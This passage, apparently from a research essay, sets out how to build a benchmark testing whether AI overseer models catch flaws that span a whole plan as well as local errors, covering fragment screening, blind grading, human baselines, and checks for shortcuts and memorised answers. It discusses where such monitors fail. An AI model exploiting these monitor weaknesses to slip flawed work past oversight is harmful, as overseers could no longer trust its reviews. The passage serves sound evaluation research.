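A lower hit rate for whole-level flaws is not enough to show that an overseer has a specific weakness, because those flaws may be harder to find in general. Psychologists face the same problem when they study schizophrenia. As *Windows to the soul* explains, patients do worse than healthy people on practically every task, so a poor result on one task need not reflect a specific impairment.

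Tasks that are too easy can hide a specific impairment. *Meta-analysis of Face Perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* compared patients' impairment in judging emotions from faces with their impairment in other judgements about faces. The impairment was 0.22 standard deviations greater for emotions on most tasks, but only 0.06 greater on tasks where scores were close to perfect. The difference between these two gaps fell just short of statistical significance.

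The benchmark's makers could therefore test many flaws on people, then choose a set of local flaws and a set of whole-level flaws that people catch equally often, perhaps 75% of the time. Sets with equal averages may still differ in how well they distinguish good overseers from bad ones. If three quarters of the flaws in a set were obvious and the rest were impossible to find, everyone would score 75%. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* checked for this difference in two memory tasks by multiplying the variance of people's scores by the reliability of the test. The results, 33 and 49, did not differ significantly, but with only 24 participants this is weak evidence that the tasks were equivalent.

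Varying difficulty deliberately would also help. The films by Riochet and colleagues cover each physical principle with 18 scenarios that differ in the number of objects, how they move, and whether the change happens in view or behind the screen. For plans, the benchmark's makers could vary the distance between conflicting lines and the size of local errors, then compare hit rates across the range.

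Flaws that are equally hard for people to catch may not be equally hard for models, so matching flaws on human results would show only whether overseers are worse than people at judging whole plans. To test whether an overseer understands a flaw, researchers could show it only the relevant lines (line 2 for the wrong total, lines 1 and 3 for the coach) and compare its performance on those with its performance on the whole plan. The table gives hit rates for three invented overseers, with arrows running from the rate on the relevant lines to the rate on the whole plan.

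| Overseer | Local flaws | Whole-level flaws | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .95 → .75 | .95 → .55 | A specific weakness for flaws in the whole |
| B | .95 → .55 | .95 → .55 | General trouble with long work |
| C | .95 → .75 | .75 → .55 | Trouble understanding some conflicts even when it sees the lines together |

All three overseers catch 55% of the whole-level flaws in complete plans, but only A's catch rate drops more for whole-level flaws than for local ones when it sees the complete plan instead of particular lines. The researchers should also show overseers the same lines from sound versions of the plans, because asking an overseer to check particular lines could make it more likely to object.

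Even a large extra loss would not reveal its cause. One possible cause is that an overseer has many more places to look for a conflict than for a local error, since a plan of 50 lines has 1,225 pairs of lines. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a long story has so many possible plot holes that it is impractical for a model to reason through them all. Varying the length of the plans would show whether the extra loss grows with the number of pairs.

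### Screening the fragments

Some flaws that seem to require reading the whole output are visible in a single part. If line 3 read "Book a coach for Monday, when the museum is closed", an overseer could reject the plan without reading line 1. Before testing any overseer, the benchmark's makers should show independent judges one fragment at a time, drawn from both sound and flawed versions, without telling them which version it comes from. They should keep an item only if no judge finds the planted flaw.

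The size of the fragments depends on the flaw. Single lines are enough for the museum plan, because its flaw shows only when two lines are compared. For a contradiction among three statements, such as the one about A, B and C, the judges should see each pair separately. For a plan that doesn't serve its purpose, they should see the steps without the purpose.

If five judges check a fragment, a flaw that half of people would notice has about a 3% chance of being missed by all five. A flaw that one person in five would notice is missed about a third of the time, so a few judges can screen out only the more obvious cases.

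Judges will also object to fragments that are fine. If each judge wrongly objects to 5% of fragments, five judges reading eight fragments will raise at least one objection to 87% of sound plans. Discarding every plan that drew an objection would leave very few, so the makers should count only objections that identify the planted flaw. They should correct any other real errors in all four versions.

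A simple program can't replace the judges. Ahuja and colleagues had a small model compare every pair of sentences in their stories. It flagged all the flawed stories and more than 90% of the sound ones, but located only 2% of the plot holes. Two sentences can seem to conflict even when the rest of the story reconciles them.

Another group of judges should then read each complete item with the intended flaw pointed out, and confirm that it is a flaw. Otherwise, an item could pass the fragment stage because nothing is wrong with it.

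### Deciding what counts as a catch

An overseer that flags anything unusual could score well without understanding the work. To prevent this, half of the base items could contain a harmless oddity in all four versions. For example, line 4 of the museum plan might have every pupil bring an odd sock for a puppet workshop. An overseer that objected to the sock would raise a false alarm on the sound version and get no credit for that objection on the flawed ones.

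Confirming that an item is sound is harder than confirming a known flaw. Ahuja and colleagues considered using altered stories as their sound items, but people would have had to search each one for any error. They used the original stories instead, and people later upheld 4% to 23% of the objections to them, depending on which model objected. But checking only disputed labels introduces a bias. Shen and colleagues point out that such labels can change only in the overseer's favour, so they rechecked all 90 of their labels.

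The benchmark should report separate hit rates for inconsistency, implausibility and omission, since an average could hide a weakness in one of them. But dividing 200 whole-level flaws among three kinds leaves about 67 of each, which widens the interval around a hit rate of .55 from about ±.07 to about ±.12. Keeping it at ±.07 for each kind would take 600 base items.

A rejection should earn full credit only if the overseer locates and explains the flaw, because it may have rejected the work for the wrong reason. For the museum plan, as in the plot-hole tests, the overseer would have to name both conflicting lines. If the flaw is a missing step, the overseer has no line to cite but could say where the step belongs. Esfahani and colleagues similarly mark the area where a missing reflection should appear.

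Graders need to judge the explanations without knowing whether the item was flawed. Shen and colleagues mixed 27 false alarms with 27 correct rejections of faulty patches so that the coders could not tell which were which. If a model does the grading, people should check a sample of its grades. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged about 90% of 50 pairs of anomaly descriptions correctly. With that error rate, a gap of a few points between two kinds of flaw could come from the grader.

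The makers should also record any concerns an overseer raises about work it accepts, because dismissing a flaw, as the Django reviewers often did, is a different failure from not noticing it.

### Comparing overseers with people

If people miss as many whole-level flaws as an overseer does, the flaws may just be hard to find. Only 32% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, recommends reporting how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI test.

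People and overseers should have the same files, tools and time limit. If the overseer can run the baker's program, people should be able to run it too, or the comparison will partly measure the value of running code. Each person should see only one version of each base item, and the overseer should judge each version in a new session. Otherwise, either could find the flaw by comparing versions.

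A full human baseline would be expensive. Ahuja and colleagues allowed about 15 minutes per story and paid $5 per answer. At those rates, three readings of all 800 items would take 600 hours and cost $12,000. Testing people on only 50 base items would cost $3,000, but a hit rate of .55 would then have a margin of error of about ±.14 if the number of items were the only source of error.

### Ruling out shortcuts and memory

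Swapping parts between partner items removes the simplest clues, but the benchmark's makers should still test for others. Motamed and colleagues did this by hiding the videos from the models. For the museum plan, the makers could hide line 1, so that nobody could know which day is wrong. A model that still separated sound plans from flawed ones would be using some other clue, such as a change in writing style.

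An overseer may also remember the right answer. Shen and colleagues tested whether Opus 5.5 could write the official fixes from the issue text alone. When they repeated the test, 9 of the 67 issues moved between groups with different levels of recall, so a single run does not reliably measure recall of an individual item. Writing new items and keeping them private would be safer. Published stories carry the same risk, since a model could recognise an unaltered original and conclude that it is sound. Ahuja and colleagues doubt that recognition helped much in their tests, because models so often objected to the originals.

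An overseer trained on part of the benchmark should be tested on flaws made by other methods. Esfahani and colleagues trained a model on physical violations, and it did much worse when they created the same violations in an unfamiliar way. They also matched the size of the altered area and the strength of the change across methods to reduce superficial clues left by the editing. For plans, people could write some of the flaws, a model could write others, and the rest could come from agents' real mistakes. Training would use only one of these sources.

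### What existing benchmarks provide

The table compares five existing tests against these requirements. "Rendered scenes" are from Esfahani and colleagues, and "Django reviews" are from Shen and colleagues. A dash marks a requirement that a test does not clearly meet.

| Requirement | IntPhys | FlawedFictions | CAVE | Rendered scenes | Django reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local and whole-level flaws crossed | – | – | – | – | – |
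| Matched versions | Yes | Partly | – | Yes | – |
| Nothing wrong in any fragment | Yes | Partly | – | – | – |
| Sound items with harmless oddities | – | Partly | – | – | – |
| Separate scores for kinds of whole-level flaw | – | – | Partly | Partly | – |
| Credit for locating and explaining | – | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Human baseline | Yes | Partly | – | Partly | – |
| Check for shortcuts | Yes | Partly | – | Yes | – |
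| Check for remembered answers | – | – | – | – | Partly |
| Flaws unlike those in training | Yes | – | Natural flaws | Yes | Natural flaws |

IntPhys comes closest to guaranteeing that every fragment looks fine, and its training films contain no impossible events. But it covers only simple physical events, and systems only have to score each film's plausibility, not explain the score. Each story in FlawedFictions is built from pieces of versions that made sense, but nobody screened those pieces separately. None of the five tests varies local and whole-level flaws independently, so none can be used for the main comparison.

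### Who decides what is implausible?

The main objection to such a benchmark is that implausibility depends on the judge. A plan for a school trip to leave at 4 a.m. may seem absurd to one teacher and sensible to another. If the makers labelled it "flawed" on their own judgment alone, the benchmark would partly measure whether an overseer agreed with them.

Much of this disagreement would disappear if each item stated the relevant facts. A 4 a.m. start is reasonable if the museum is 300 miles away and odd if it is across town. For the remaining cases, the benchmark could record several people's ratings of how implausible each version is, instead of reducing them to yes or no. If nine people in ten find a plan implausible, an overseer should probably flag it. If four in ten do, either verdict is reasonable, and the item is more useful for testing whether overseers flag plans more often as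 more people find them implausible.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues collected ratings of this kind for the photographs in CAVE. Three people rated each anomaly from 1 to 5 for how serious, how surprising and how hard to notice it was. The researchers measured agreement on seriousness with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The result was .62, so the raters disagreed 38% as much as they would have by chance. They agreed less about how surprising the anomalies were, and surprise is closer to implausibility.

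Such statistics can mislead when most items get the same rating. Suppose two people sort 100 anomalies into "obvious" and "hidden". They both call 90 obvious, and each calls a different 5 of the others hidden. They agree on 90% of the anomalies, but alpha is about −.05, because two people who each say "hidden" 5% of the time would agree about 90% of the time by chance. Gwet's coefficient estimates chance agreement differently and gives .89 for the same answers. Most anomalies in CAVE were rated easy to notice, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a version of Gwet's coefficient for those ratings and got .76. A benchmark should report both measures, because either one alone could make the labels look worthless or excellent.

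Agreement among raters also doesn't prove that they are right. People accept many false shadows in pictures, so raters could agree that an impossible scene looks fine. Labels should come from geometry, logic or running the code whenever these can settle the question. Plans like the 4 a.m. coach have no such check and still need ratings, so a score on them can show only how closely an overseer's judgement matches the raters'.
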